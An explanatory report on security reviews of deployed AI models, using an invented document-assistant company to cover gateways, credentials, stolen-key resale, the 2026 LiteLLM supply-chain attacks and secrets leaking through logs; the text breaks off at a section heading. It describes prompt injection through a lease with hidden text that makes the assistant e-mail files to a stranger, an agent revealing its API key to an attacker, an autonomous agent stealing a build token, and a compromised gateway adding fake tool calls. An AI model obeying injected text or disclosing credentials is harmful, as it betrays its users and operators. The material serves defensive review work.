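# Security reviews of deployed AI models: API gateways, model access and attacks at inference time

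## A deployed model and what a security review of it must protect

A security review of a deployed AI model assesses whether the model and the systems around it are secure enough to enter or remain in service. A model is deployed once real users, or their programs, can send it requests and act on its answers. Much of the work is checking passwords, permissions and logs, as it is for any networked software. But a language model, a program that produces text in reply to text, can leak data or set off a harmful action in response to a request that has passed all of those checks.

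Security reviews of deployed models, or deployment reviews for short, have spread quickly. In surveys by the World Economic Forum, the share of organisations that assess the security of their AI tools rose from 37% in 2025 to 64% in 2026. In 2026, 40% reported periodic reviews rather than a single assessment. An assessment could be a short questionnaire or weeks of testing, so these figures are weak evidence of quality.

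### The path of one request

Wrenfield, an invented company, sells a document assistant to 2,000 business customers. Their staff upload contracts, invoices and reports, ask questions about them, and can have the assistant write and send e-mail. The assistant uses two models. One is an open-weight model, which means its developer has published its parameters for anyone to download. Wrenfield runs it on its own servers and has fine-tuned it (trained it further) on examples of document work, some of them from customers who agreed to share their files. The other model is stronger and runs on its vendor's machines, and Wrenfield calls it over the internet with a secret key. Most customers use the assistant through Wrenfield's web page, but some have connected their own software to it.

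Suppose an employee of a property firm uploads a lease, asks how much notice the tenant must give, and tells the assistant to e-mail the answer to the tenant. A client program, here the web application behind Wrenfield's page, combines the request with the text of the lease and Wrenfield's standing instructions to the model, known as the system prompt. It then sends them all through an API (application programming interface). *Guidelines for API Protection for Cloud-Native Systems* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an API as a collection of commands, or endpoints, that defines how two pieces of software communicate.

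The bundle arrives at the gateway, the server that every request to a model should pass through. A gateway matches each request to its endpoint, applies the rules for that endpoint and routes the request to a running service. To apply the rules, it needs to establish who is making the request. The principal is the person, program or agent to which the gateway attributes a request, and a credential is the secret or signed token that the principal uses to prove its identity. NIST asks for checks on the identity of both the software that sends the request and the end user who triggered it. If Wrenfield's gateway checked only the software, it could identify the web application but not which of the 2,000 customers the request came from, and one firm's employee might open another firm's lease.

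The gateway then picks a model, in this example Wrenfield's own. The text first goes through an input filter, a program (often a small model itself) that blocks or cleans text that looks harmful. It then goes to the inference server, the software that loads the model and computes its answers. The server cuts the text into tokens, fragments about as long as a short word, so a 6,000-word lease becomes roughly 8,000 tokens. (These are unrelated to access tokens, which prove identity.) The model is mostly a very large set of numbers, the model weights, whose values come from training. The server runs the tokens through the weights to get a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Every token, whether in the input or the answer, takes computing time.

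At this step, the system prompt, the question and the lease all reach the model as a single sequence of tokens. NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, traces many weaknesses of language-model applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions. A sentence in the lease that reads like an instruction to the assistant arrives in the same form as an instruction from Wrenfield.

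An output filter checks the answer for material such as another customer's personal data, and the gateway then returns the answer to the client program. The model cannot send e-mail itself, because it can only produce text. It writes a request for an e-mail in an agreed format, and the client program sends the message using a credential that Wrenfield holds. If the gateway had picked the vendor's model, the bundle would have left Wrenfield's network with Wrenfield's key attached, and the vendor's gateway and inference server would have handled it where Wrenfield could not see.

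Each part of the path writes to a log, a time-stamped record of events. A useful log holds the user, time, input, output and model version, according to *Input threats*, a page of the OWASP AI Exchange, the public AI security guide from the software-security organisation OWASP. For actions such as the e-mail, it should also hold the tool, its arguments, and whether a person approved. The model version is easy to forget, but without it an investigator may be unable to reproduce the fault. A log this complete also contains the lease, so an attacker who cannot reach the documents may target the log instead.

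These controls protect Wrenfield only if every call to the model goes through the gateway. NIST observes that callers inside an organisation often use internal APIs without going through a gateway, and that many organisations have incomplete inventories of the APIs they run. An engineer's forgotten test script that calls the inference server directly would skip the identity check, the limits, the filters and probably the log.

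### What is worth protecting, and from whom

| Asset | At Wrenfield | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The fine-tuned file on its servers | A rival runs the same model without the cost of training it |
| Abilities | What both models can do, whoever holds the files | Someone trains a copy on the answers, or gets help that the model should refuse |
| Customer data | Documents, questions, answers, logs, training examples | One customer reads another's contracts |
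| Credentials | The vendor key, the e-mail credential, customers' keys | A stranger acts, and spends, as Wrenfield |
| Computing budget | Server time and the vendor's bill | The service stalls, or the bill jumps |
| Actions | E-mail sent for customers | Fraudulent messages, or documents mailed to an outsider |

Lists of what to protect usually put the model's weights first. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), by the US National Security Agency and six other agencies from five countries, calls them "a particularly critical component to protect" because they embody the computing power, data and algorithmic work that went into training. That reasoning fits the vendor's weights better than Wrenfield's. Anyone can download the base of Wrenfield's model, so a thief would gain only the fine-tuning and any traces of customers' files it left in the weights.

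Using a public base model also has a drawback. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* points out that attackers who have a model, or a similar one, can prepare their inputs efficiently and without being noticed. An attacker could download Wrenfield's base model, test inputs on it for weeks, and appear in Wrenfield's logs only when they launched the attack. Some of those inputs may fail on the fine-tuned version, but trying them takes little effort.

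The likely attackers are an outsider with no account, a paying customer, a competitor, an insider and the author of a document that the model reads. It helps to sort them by what they control, as NIST's taxonomy does. A paying customer has query access, meaning they can send the model inputs and study the outputs. A competitor will probably have the same access through an ordinary account, and differs only in purpose and perhaps in the volume of queries, which credentials don't show. Query access is more useful to an attacker if Wrenfield's API returns the model's probabilities along with its words.

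An outsider must obtain a credential or find an unguarded path before he can do any of this. An insider may start with far more access, including what NIST calls model control, the ability to change the model's weights.

Unlike the others, the author of a document needs no account. He has what NIST calls resource control, the power to change material that the model will read while it runs. For example, a tenant can return a lease with a paragraph in white text on a white page. The tenant never touches the gateway, because an honest employee of the property firm sends the lease to Wrenfield's model under the employee's own credential.

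### Attacks on a model in service

Inference is the computing of an answer with a trained model, and an inference-time attack targets a model in service through its inputs or by observing its answers. OWASP AI Exchange uses the term for cases in which an attacker crafts inputs to a deployed system. Read strictly, that would exclude someone who sends ordinary questions and times the replies, but it makes more sense to include him. In NIST's scheme, an attacker may want to disrupt the service, turn the model against its purpose, extract restricted information, or get around the owner's limits on its use.

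Two other kinds of attack fall outside the definition. A thief who breaks into Wrenfield's storage and copies the weight file has stolen the model without sending it a request. The defences are the same as for any valuable file, and NSA recommends encryption, isolated storage and a rule that two people must be involved in any access. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or alters training examples, so the damage happens before the model goes into service. Wrenfield is exposed to this through the files customers share for fine-tuning.

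Attackers combine methods across these boundaries. OWASP AI Exchange describes one attacker who plants poisoned examples and later sends inputs that exploit the corrupted behaviour, and another who steals a model to craft inputs against the deployed one. Someone can also learn whether a person's record was in the training data either by breaking into the database or by feeding that record to the finished model and studying the details of its output. A review that covers only the storage, or only the model's answers, would miss one of these routes.

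Reviewers also have weaker assurance against inference-time attacks than they may be used to. Much of modern cryptography has formal proofs of security under stated conditions. NIST notes that no comparable proofs exist for the machine-learning algorithms in wide use, and that defenders adopt many countermeasures because these appear to work in practice. Testing a filter can't establish that it will stop attacks the testers didn't try.

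### Who answers for which part

Wrenfield did not build either model, and it controls one of them far more than the other. OWASP AI Exchange distinguishes three arrangements:

- A company that calls a hosted model leaves the model and its servers to the supplier. It still has to secure its own application, prompts, retrieved data, identities, tool permissions, output handling and monitoring.
- A company that runs someone else's model on its own servers takes on all of that, and also the choice of model, the integrity of the files, isolation, patching and capacity.
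- A company that trains or adapts a model answers in addition for the training data, the evaluation and the decision to release.

Wrenfield is in the first position with the vendor's model and in the second and third with its own. For mixed cases like this, OWASP AI Exchange advises organisations to record duties for each component instead of putting one label on the product. This matters because guidance may cover only part of a deployment. NSA's advice, for example, is for organisations that run externally developed systems themselves, and it expressly excludes those that use systems deployed by others. It therefore covers Wrenfield's own servers but not its use of the vendor's model.

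The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), uses an example accident to show how the duties divide. A prompt injection (text that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user or operator) gets past a customer chatbot's protections and exposes personal data from a connected database. The model's developer is responsible for the base model's susceptibility and for documenting known weaknesses, and the platform provider for the isolation that limits the damage. The application developer is responsible for input checks and for the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The deploying organisation is responsible for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot could reach, and having a plan for incidents. Wrenfield would fill three of these four roles if it ran the model on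 its own servers, and two if it used the vendor's model.

CoSAI's guiding rule is that each component should have exactly one accountable party, but its own tables don't always follow it. For documents that an application retrieves and gives to a model, the tables list the cloud customer as accountable when it runs everything itself, but list accountability as shared when it builds on a managed platform. Sharing accountability is awkward here because attackers can use these documents to get their own text to the model. Wrenfield would do better to take sole accountability in both cases.

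The assistant's e-mail raises the question of who is accountable for its actions. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) proposes an "agent owner", who bears final accountability for everything an agent does and cannot delegate it. That owner might be Wrenfield, because it built the assistant, or the property firm, because the message is sent on its behalf. CoSAI assigns accountability according to how independently the assistant acts. Accountability stays mainly with the user's organisation while a person initiates each action. It moves to the application developer, here Wrenfield, once the assistant carries out an approved plan or acts within set limits under supervision. CoSAI leaves liability to law and contracts, so Wrenfield's terms with its customers need to cover it.

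A supplier's involvement is a poor excuse in any case. CoSAI cites a Canadian court that ordered an airline to pay a customer $812.02 after the airline refused to honour what its chatbot had told him about bereavement fares. Nobody had attacked the chatbot. Where Wrenfield cannot apply a control itself, OWASP AI Exchange recommends making the control a requirement on the supplier and checking the evidence. NSA similarly tells deployers to require the system's main developer to provide a threat model, which describes who might attack the system and how. Wrenfield can write that requirement into its contract with the vendor, but it may have nobody to ask about a model it downloaded for free.

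### What the review decides

At the end of a deployment review, someone has to decide whether the system may go into service, go into service with conditions, or wait. Some risk will remain whatever the controls, and a named person has to accept or refuse it. Reviewers gather evidence for that decision by asking who can get in, what they may use once they are in, and what they can do through permitted requests.

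For Wrenfield, the first question covers stolen keys, the forgotten test script and the identity checks at the gateway. The second covers whether a given customer may use the vendor's stronger model, how much they may use it, and whether the assistant may send e-mail on their behalf. The third covers inference-time attacks, and the tenant's doctored lease shows why reviewers need to ask it separately. The property firm's employee has a valid credential and is allowed to use the assistant and its e-mail, so reviewers would find no problem under the first two questions, but the lease may still cause the assistant to e-mail the firm's documents to a stranger.

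An approval covers only the system that the reviewers examined. OWASP AI Exchange warns that a change of model, prompt, document source, tool or threshold can invalidate earlier evidence, and that conclusions about a model do not automatically apply to the application around it. NSA asks for a full evaluation of a new model version, including security tests, before redeployment. Wrenfield can schedule that evaluation for the model on its own servers. The vendor may update its model on its own timetable, so Wrenfield needs either a contract that requires the vendor to give notice or a way to pin the version it calls.

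## How callers are identified: API keys, tokens and the gateway

A gateway has to check who is calling and whether that caller may have what they ask for. *Access Controls*, a page of a security guide from the US research institute RAND, calls the first check authentication (verifying a claimed identity) and the second authorisation (granting or denying the request).

Suppose the property firm has connected its own software to Wrenfield's assistant, and the software requests a summary of document 4817. The request carries the firm's key, and the gateway authenticates it. But document 4817 is a dental clinic's contract. Perhaps someone at the firm mistyped a number, or was trying numbers in turn to see what came back. If Wrenfield's document store returns the contract, the system has leaked the file even though it identified the caller correctly. RAND repeats OWASP's advice to validate permissions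 on every request and to make sure that nobody can get access to a document by guessing its number. The gateway probably can't do this alone, because it can identify the firm but not the owner of each document. The document store has to check permissions as well.

### What each kind of credential proves

A static API key is a long random string that the caller sends with every request. The gateway looks it up in a table to find the principal it belongs to. This proves only that the sender has a copy of the string, and people copy these strings into scripts, shared files and public code repositories. A thief can use the key from any machine until somebody revokes it.

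OAuth 2.0, a standard for giving programs access to services, has a procedure called client credentials for programs that act without a person present:

1. The program sends an identifier and a secret to an authorisation server, which is separate from the gateway.
2. The authorisation server checks them and returns an access token that is valid for a short time, often an hour or less. The token usually states which program it was issued to, which service it is for, what it permits and when it expires. The server signs that statement with a private key.
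3. The program attaches the token to each request.
4. The gateway checks the signature with the server's public key, then checks the expiry time, the service and the permissions. If anyone has altered the token, the signature check fails.

Anyone who steals a token can use it until it expires. Stealing the program's secret is more useful, because the thief can keep requesting new tokens until someone cancels the secret. However, the secret is harder to intercept than a static key, because the program sends it only to the authorisation server.

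Short token lifetimes limit the loss from theft, but the loss may still be large. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes a case in which a thief ran up nearly $1 million in under eight hours, or roughly $125,000 an hour. At that rate, a stolen token with fifteen minutes left could cost its owner about $31,000.

Mutual TLS identifies callers without sending a reusable secret. TLS is the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Normally only the server proves its identity, using a certificate that ties its name to a public key and is signed by a trusted authority. In mutual TLS the client has a certificate too. As the connection opens, the client uses its private key to sign data specific to that connection. The gateway checks this signature against the public key in the client's certificate, and checks that it trusts the authority that signed the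 certificate. An attacker who records the traffic or copies the certificate still can't impersonate the client without the private key or control of the machine that holds it.

Mutual TLS is more work to run because every client needs a certificate that someone has to renew. Wrenfield could reasonably require it between its own servers, but probably not from 2,000 customers. Reviewers should also check where the encrypted connection ends. If it ends at a load balancer in front of the gateway, which then passes the caller's name in a header, the gateway must refuse that header from any other source. Otherwise, callers could enter any name.

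A fault that disables any of these checks can leave the system open. METR (2026), an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, reports that this happened to one of its researchers in March 2026. The researcher ran agents on a personal cloud server behind a Google login. The web application, which the researcher had built largely by prompting an AI, had a flaw that silently disabled the login and left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server, asked an agent for its API key, and got it. A reviewer can test for this failure by stopping the login service, or sending an expired token, and confirming that the system refuses the request.

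### Virtual keys, scope and revocation

The gateway can let Wrenfield's developers call the vendor's model without giving them the vendor's key. It keeps that key and issues each caller a virtual key, which it checks on each request and replaces with the vendor's key before forwarding the request. A stolen virtual key doesn't work if it is sent directly to the vendor, and Wrenfield can cancel one developer's key without affecting anyone else. However, a thief can still use the stolen key to run up charges through the gateway. The gateway also holds the real vendor keys in one place, which is one reason attackers have targeted LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway.

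A credential with limited scope permits only what its holder needs. The key stolen from METR gave access only to public models, because METR keeps its keys for unreleased models behind separate barriers. METR believes the thief reached no sensitive data. The most dangerous permission to give a key is probably the power to create other keys. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes attackers who use stolen developer accounts to make new keys, remove billing limits and disable alerts and logging. A key meant for querying a model should permit none of these actions.

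Revoking a credential means making its issuer stop accepting it, and rotating one means replacing it with another. Menow's *Des accès à l'IA volés puis revendus* points out that putting a new key in a configuration file does not disable the old one, which works until the provider revokes it. For routine rotation, Wrenfield can issue the new key, wait until the log shows that nobody uses the old one, and then revoke it. After a theft, it should revoke the old key first and accept the outage.

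Revoking a stolen key may not be enough to keep an attacker out. METR's attacker had also added their own login key to the server. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* describes a thief who evaded rate limits by continually creating and deleting service accounts (accounts for programs rather than people). The gateway can verify a signed token without contacting the authorisation server, so the token may keep working until it expires, even after the server has cancelled the account. To prevent this, the gateway also has to check a list of cancelled tokens.

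### Agents as callers

An agent is a program in which a model chooses the next step and calls tools to carry it out. Wrenfield's assistant is a simple agent. When it e-mails the tenant, authority passes from the employee to the web application, then to the assistant, which calls the e-mail service. This is a delegation chain, and the e-mail service can identify only the last caller in it, the assistant.

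If the assistant uses one credential for all customers, the e-mail service cannot identify which employee the assistant is sending a message for, or check whether that employee was allowed to send it. Wrenfield could pass on the employee's own token instead, but then the assistant could do anything the employee can, and the logs would attribute the assistant's actions to the employee.

An OAuth extension called token exchange works better. Before the assistant calls the e-mail service, it trades the token it received for a new one that names the employee as the person it acts for and the assistant as the actor. The new token works only at the e-mail service and permits only sending mail. The service can then refuse the request if either the employee or the assistant lacks permission. In a longer chain, each exchange should give the next program no more permissions than the previous one had.

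The OWASP AI Exchange asks for the same information in the logs: who acted under whose authority, the identity behind each tool call, and an identifier that links the steps. It also says operators must be able to revoke an agent's credentials without the agent's cooperation.

An agent that has been misled still passes all these checks. If the doctored lease gets the assistant to e-mail the firm's files to a stranger (a prompt injection), the token correctly names the employee and the assistant, its signature is valid, and both have permission to send e-mail. Identity checks can still limit the damage. An assistant acting for one employee should reach only the documents that employee can open. A token that allowed mail only to the tenant's address would have stopped this message, provided something other than the model had set the address before the model read the lease.

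Agents can also reveal any credential they can read, as METR's agent did. If a gateway on a separate machine had attached the key after the agent wrote its request, the agent would have had no key to reveal.

### The trade in stolen access

Stolen keys are easy to sell. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024), a report for the security company Sysdig, named the practice of using stolen credentials to run language models while the victim pays. The attackers it describes took cloud credentials from a server running a vulnerable version of Laravel, a web framework, and had a script that tested credentials against ten AI services. On one service, the script asked a model for an answer of minus one tokens. The service returned an error about the number if the credential worked and "access denied" if it didn't, and the model never ran in either case. The attackers also checked whether the victim was recording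 prompts.

Brucato's often-repeated figure of $46,080 a day in losses is a worst-case calculation, not an actual bill. It assumes 500,000 tokens a minute at an average of $0.016 per thousand, or $8 a minute, in each of four cloud regions around the clock.

The harm can go beyond money. In July 2024, Microsoft found that someone was using its customers' keys to generate illicit content, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. It sued ten unnamed people that December. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) named four of them as members of a network the company calls Storm-2139. By Microsoft's account, the network scraped exposed keys from public sources, altered the services to get around their safeguards, and resold access with instructions for making sexual images of celebrities without their consent.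 A court order allowed Microsoft to seize a website the network relied on. Microsoft says in its complaint that some defendants had versions of oai-reverse-proxy, an open-source program for sharing access to models. Brucato had also seen signs of this program in the 2024 attack.

By 2026 investigators were reporting actual losses. The broadest set of cases is in *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), which Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote with Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Help Net Security and TechRadar covered the report.

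| Case | How the thief got in | Use and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier of Jet Night, a resale service (Help Net Security) | Stolen API keys | Over 500,000 calls in under eight hours; nearly $1 million |
| A group that Google tracks as UNC6993 (Help Net Security, TechRadar) | A misconfigured service account key; also a fake sign-up page where visitors pasted in active access tokens | Tried to create more keys; over $100,000 |
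| METR | A disabled login, then an agent that revealed its key | Three weeks of use; credits worth about $600,000, which METR had received free |
| A client of Unit 42 | Credentials left exposed by accident | On a resale service within minutes; nearly $1 million |

Some of these cases may overlap, so adding up the losses could count some twice. The figures are also a poor guide to what a typical victim loses, because security companies tend to see the worst incidents and have products to sell. METR had no such product, and its explanation for missing the theft for three weeks is believable. Heavy use was normal there, and it received no bill because it was using free credits.

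Google's investigators found that attackers most often got in with a stolen cloud credential, such as a service account key or an active session token. One group collected keys from public code repositories and tested them with requests too small to set off the victim's alerts. Unit 42 reports that attackers also steal credentials through phishing, password-stealing malware and poisoned packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. These packages copy themselves into whatever the developer releases next.

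Jet Night charges about $60 a month for supposedly unlimited access, compared with $100 to $250 for a similar legitimate subscription, and Google believes it can only profit by using stolen keys. Resale services like this are built much like a company's own gateway. They hold the real keys, give customers substitutes and meter their use. Many also rotate through a pool of keys, so the service may barely be interrupted when one victim revokes a key. A Google analyst quoted in Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* (2026) said his team had seen only a few such incidents at the start of 2026. The same article cites a September Google report that found average prices for AI accounts on underground forums had more than doubled during the year.

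### Whether the gateway is the only way in

A gateway protects a model only if no other network path reaches the inference server. By default, some widely used inference servers accept requests without credentials, so anyone who can connect to one can use the model.

Attackers search for these servers. Sysdig reports automated scans for default ports, exposed development servers and APIs without authentication. In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) used decoys that imitated exposed AI systems and recorded 35,000 attack sessions in 40 days, about one every 100 seconds. A single scanner can account for many sessions, so the session count is a poor measure of the number of attackers, but Wrenfield shouldn't count on an exposed server going unnoticed.

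A reviewer could check Wrenfield's own model like this:

1. List every machine that loads the model, including test servers. Wrenfield's inventory may be incomplete, so the reviewer should also search its cloud accounts and the public records of new website certificates, where METR suspects that its attacker found the exposed server.
2. Read the firewall rules. NSA recommends allow lists, which block every connection they don't name. The inference server's list should contain the gateway and very little else.
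3. Send a request directly to the inference server from the open internet, from an office laptop and from another server on the internal network. All three should fail. The same request should succeed through the gateway, because a badly formed request would fail everywhere and prove nothing.
4. Compare the logs. If the gateway forwarded 41,200 requests in a day and the inference server received 41,950, the reviewer has 750 to explain. Retries and automatic health checks may account for some of them.

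Firewall rules can change by mistake, so the inference server should also require mutual TLS from the gateway. The reviewer can test this by connecting without a certificate from an address on the allow list.

Wrenfield can't close the direct path to the vendor's model, because the vendor's API is open to the internet. Anyone with a copy of the vendor's key can bypass Wrenfield's gateway, so the reviewer has to search for copies in code and scripts, and compare the vendor's usage records with the gateway's log. Some vendors let customers restrict a key to their own network addresses. Unit 42 recommends such network boundaries because they stop a stolen key from working on a reseller's machines.

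## Attacks on the gateway and the inference server

The gateway checks every credential, so an attacker who takes over the gateway no longer needs one. Wrenfield's gateway also holds the vendor's key, passes on every question, document and answer, and stores the rules for which customer may use which model. The attacker could copy the key, read contracts as they pass through, and create virtual keys with no limits.

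The attacker could also change the answers. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* demonstrates how a compromised gateway can add tool calls to the answers it returns to agents such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The agent normally can't tell that the model didn't write them. At Wrenfield, a false tool call could send an e-mail nobody asked for.

The best-documented attacks of 2026 were on the open-source gateway LiteLLM. ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* puts its downloads at 97 million a month, though many of these probably come from automated systems that download it again for every build. Some attackers exploited errors in LiteLLM's code. Others put malicious code into the packages that people install, in one case using a leaked key that nobody had revoked. Users had to update to fix the errors, but some installed the malicious code by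 updating.

### The poisoned packages of March 2026

In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that the victims then install themselves. On March 24, a criminal group called TeamPCP published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public library of Python packages. The attack had started almost a month earlier at a different project, Trivy, a program that scans software for known weaknesses. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) and Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026) give the sequence:

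1. In late February, an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw took a privileged access token from Trivy's build system.
2. On March 1, Trivy's owner, Aqua Security, replaced its credentials. It didn't replace them all at once, and the attacker may have seen some of the new ones.
3. On March 19, TeamPCP used the access that remained to publish a malicious version of Trivy.
4. LiteLLM's build system installed the new Trivy automatically. The malicious scanner could read the secrets on that system, including the tokens for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI.
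5. On March 24, TeamPCP published LiteLLM 1.82.7 and, 13 minutes later, 1.82.8.

Version 1.82.7 of LiteLLM ran its malicious code only when a program loaded the package. Version 1.82.8 also ran it whenever Python started, even if nothing on the machine used LiteLLM. The code searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and AI vendors' keys, and sent what it found to the attackers. A mistake in the malware exposed it by starting so many processes that machines crashed. The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026) credits Callum McMahon of Futuresearch with discovering the attack, and says it was noticed when the package crashed inside Cursor, a code editor. PyPI blocked both versions after about 40 minutes.

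In August, the security company Hudson Rock obtained 153 gigabytes of stolen data and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains. Of the 2,188 organisations in SOCRadar's records, 2,085 (95%) appeared before March 24, so the malicious Trivy probably exposed most of them. That would contradict Hudson Rock's co-founder, who told Help Net Security that all the data came from the 40 minutes. These counts cover organisations whose secrets may have leaked and don't show how many of those secrets anyone used.

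LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that its official Docker image, a ready-made package of the gateway and everything it needs, was not affected because it pins its dependencies, meaning it names the exact version of each component to install. If LiteLLM's build system had also pinned Trivy, it would not have installed the malicious version of that scanner.

Pinning a version label does not always protect a project, however. TeamPCP also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on one Trivy component to malicious code, so most projects that specified an old version by its label got malware. Pinning a hash, a fingerprint computed from a file's contents, is safer because the installation fails if the contents have changed.

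### Errors in the gateway's own code

Pinned software keeps its old flaws until someone changes the pinned version, and LiteLLM had several flaws that needed quick fixes. The last column of this table gives a control, other than installing the fix, that would probably have interrupted an attack.

| Flaw | What an attacker needed | What it gave them | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (CVE-2026-42208) | A network path to the gateway | Access to the database of virtual keys and vendor credentials | A firewall that admits only known callers |
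| Command injection (CVE-2026-42271) | Any valid key | The power to run commands on the gateway's machine | A check that the user is an administrator |
| Missing permission check (CVE-2026-35029) | Any account, even read-only | An administrator's powers, then the power to run code | The same check, on every administrative function |
| Request redirection (CVE-2026-59823) | Any account | The vendors' keys | A firewall that lets the gateway connect only to its vendors |

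The SQL injection was in the code that checks keys. LiteLLM looks up each virtual key in a database using a command written in SQL, and a specially written key could change that command. Dholakia and Jaffer, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, write in *Security Update* that they released a fix, version 1.83.7, before announcing the flaw. ThaiCERT's *SQL Injection Vulnerability Found in LiteLLM* (2026), which cites Sysdig, reports attempts to exploit the flaw about 36 hours after it appeared in a public advisory database. The attackers targeted the tables that hold virtual keys and vendor credentials, though ThaiCERT knew of no confirmed use of stolen keys.

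Many maintenance schedules are slower than that. If a company installs updates once a week, and a fix and its advisory appear together at a random moment, the company will still be running the old version 36 hours later about 79% of the time (132 of 168 hours). In October, LiteLLM (2026) announced a private registry that will distribute fixes for the worst flaws before they become public, because attackers with AI agents can work out an attack from a public fix. Users outside the registry will get those fixes later.

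LiteLLM encrypts the vendor credentials in its database, so a thief who copies them also needs the encryption key. But according to LiteLLM's *Rotating the Master Key*, if the operator has not set a separate encryption key, the gateway uses its master key, which is also the administrator's credential. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz scanned about 3,000 LiteLLM gateways open to the internet and found that nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no credential. Those gateways would remain exposed after a code update unless their operators also changed the settings.

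The command injection was in a feature for testing connections to outside tools. LiteLLM checked that the user had a valid key, but not that the user was an administrator, before running a start-up command the user supplied. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed the flaw as exploited in June but gave no details of the attacks.

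Researchers at Horizon3.ai found that attackers could exploit the flaw without the key by combining it with another flaw in Starlette, a web framework that LiteLLM uses. Probably few gateways were vulnerable to this combination. OSV's *LiteLLM*, an entry in a public database of open-source flaws, states that most deployments are not affected because a properly configured reverse proxy (a server that receives requests first and passes them on) blocks the bypass.

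Version 1.83.7 limited the testing feature to administrators. Elektroniktidningen's *AI:s säkerhetspatch knäcktes på en sekund* later reported that researchers at TrendAI had bypassed a fix for this flaw in less than a second. According to the project's version history, its developers had used AI to write the fix. Of 4,459 gateways that TrendAI found open to the internet, 65% were running a version older than the fix. Wrenfield should install fixes promptly and, in case a fix fails, run the gateway on a machine that holds nothing else of value.

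On October 13, the security company Check Point published its findings on the missing permission check and the request redirection. ITPro reports that a user could exploit the missing check to read files on the server, replace the administrator's credentials and make the gateway download and run code. Using the redirection flaw, a user could make the gateway send its requests, including the vendor's key, to a server of their choice.

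Infosecurity Magazine gives 1.83.9 as the first safe version, but LiteLLM had already announced the permission flaw in April and said that version 1.83.0 fixed it. Whichever account is right, a company that updated to 1.83.0 in April and stopped there should move to 1.83.9 or later.

### The leaked key behind the October release

LiteLLM tightened its release process after March. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, only an account tied to one laptop in its office could publish a release. On October 21, LiteLLM's own release system nevertheless published a malicious version, 1.107.0. The Vanguard USA (2026) summarises the project's analysis of how this happened:

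- On May 27, a configuration file with the master key to an experimental service, the LiteLLM Agent Platform, went into a public code repository. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key.
- On October 10, 136 days later, the attacker used that key to enter the platform and took a GitHub token from it. The platform needed the token only to propose changes to code. But the token belonged to the organisation's owner, so it gave the attacker control of all LiteLLM's repositories.
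- The attacker used this control to steal similar tokens from two engineers.
- Earlier in the week of the release, the team had relaxed the laptop rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker started one with the first engineer's token and approved it with the second's.

Revoking the master key in May would have stopped this attack at the first step. A GitHub token that could only propose changes, or the laptop rule, would have stopped it later. Requiring two approvals didn't help, because one attacker held both engineers' tokens. The signatures on LiteLLM's packages didn't help either, because a signature can show which system built a package but not that the code is safe. IT-Administrator explains that the attacker pointed the genuine release system at a repository whose name differed from the real one by a hyphen, and the system signed what it built from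 there.

The package was on PyPI for less than two hours and had about 49,000 downloads. Like version 1.82.8 in March, it ran whenever Python started. It also tried to copy vendor credentials from the databases of LiteLLM gateways. Within about four and a half hours, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

This was another supply-chain attack on LiteLLM's users, made possible by LiteLLM's failure to revoke a leaked key. The users could not revoke the key themselves and had no reason to know that it had leaked, but pinning a version would again have protected them. In both March and October, a company had known about a leaked credential for weeks or months before attackers used it to reach LiteLLM's users.

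### Secrets in logs

LiteLLM gave a different explanation on the day of the October attack. It believed the attacker had found GitHub tokens in the logs of an internal gateway, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*. Claude Code sometimes includes a user's GitHub token in the body of a response, and a gateway that logs responses then stores the token. LiteLLM has since warned that parts of its early account were inaccurate or incomplete, so the October attack is weak evidence that attackers get tokens from gateway logs.

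An earlier bug is better evidence that gateways can log secrets. LiteLLM (2026) reported in March that if an operator's custom filter returned the whole request, the log could include the caller's API key in plain text. Administrators could read the key, and so could anyone with access to the monitoring system that received the logs. LiteLLM does not know how long the bug existed.

A gateway should log an identifier for each key instead of the key itself, and remove anything that looks like a key from prompts and answers before storing them. The removal step will miss some secrets, such as ordinary passwords. Wrenfield can test both measures by sending a fake key through the gateway, once as a credential and once inside a document, and searching every log for it.

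Secrets in prompts can also leak from companies further along the path. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* describes a test that the security company Dragos ran from July to November. Dragos put fake credentials and web links into about two million prompts and sent them through AI hosting companies. Each credential or link appeared in only one prompt, so any use of it proved that someone had read that prompt. Intruders used the planted Amazon keys for tens of thousands of calls. They had also read prompts marked for zero data retention, a setting that should prevent a host from storing prompts.

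OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many hosts, dropped three of them as a result. Wrenfield is less exposed because it sends its requests to one vendor, but a gateway that chooses hosts automatically could send customers' contracts to unvetted companies.

### Flaws in inference servers

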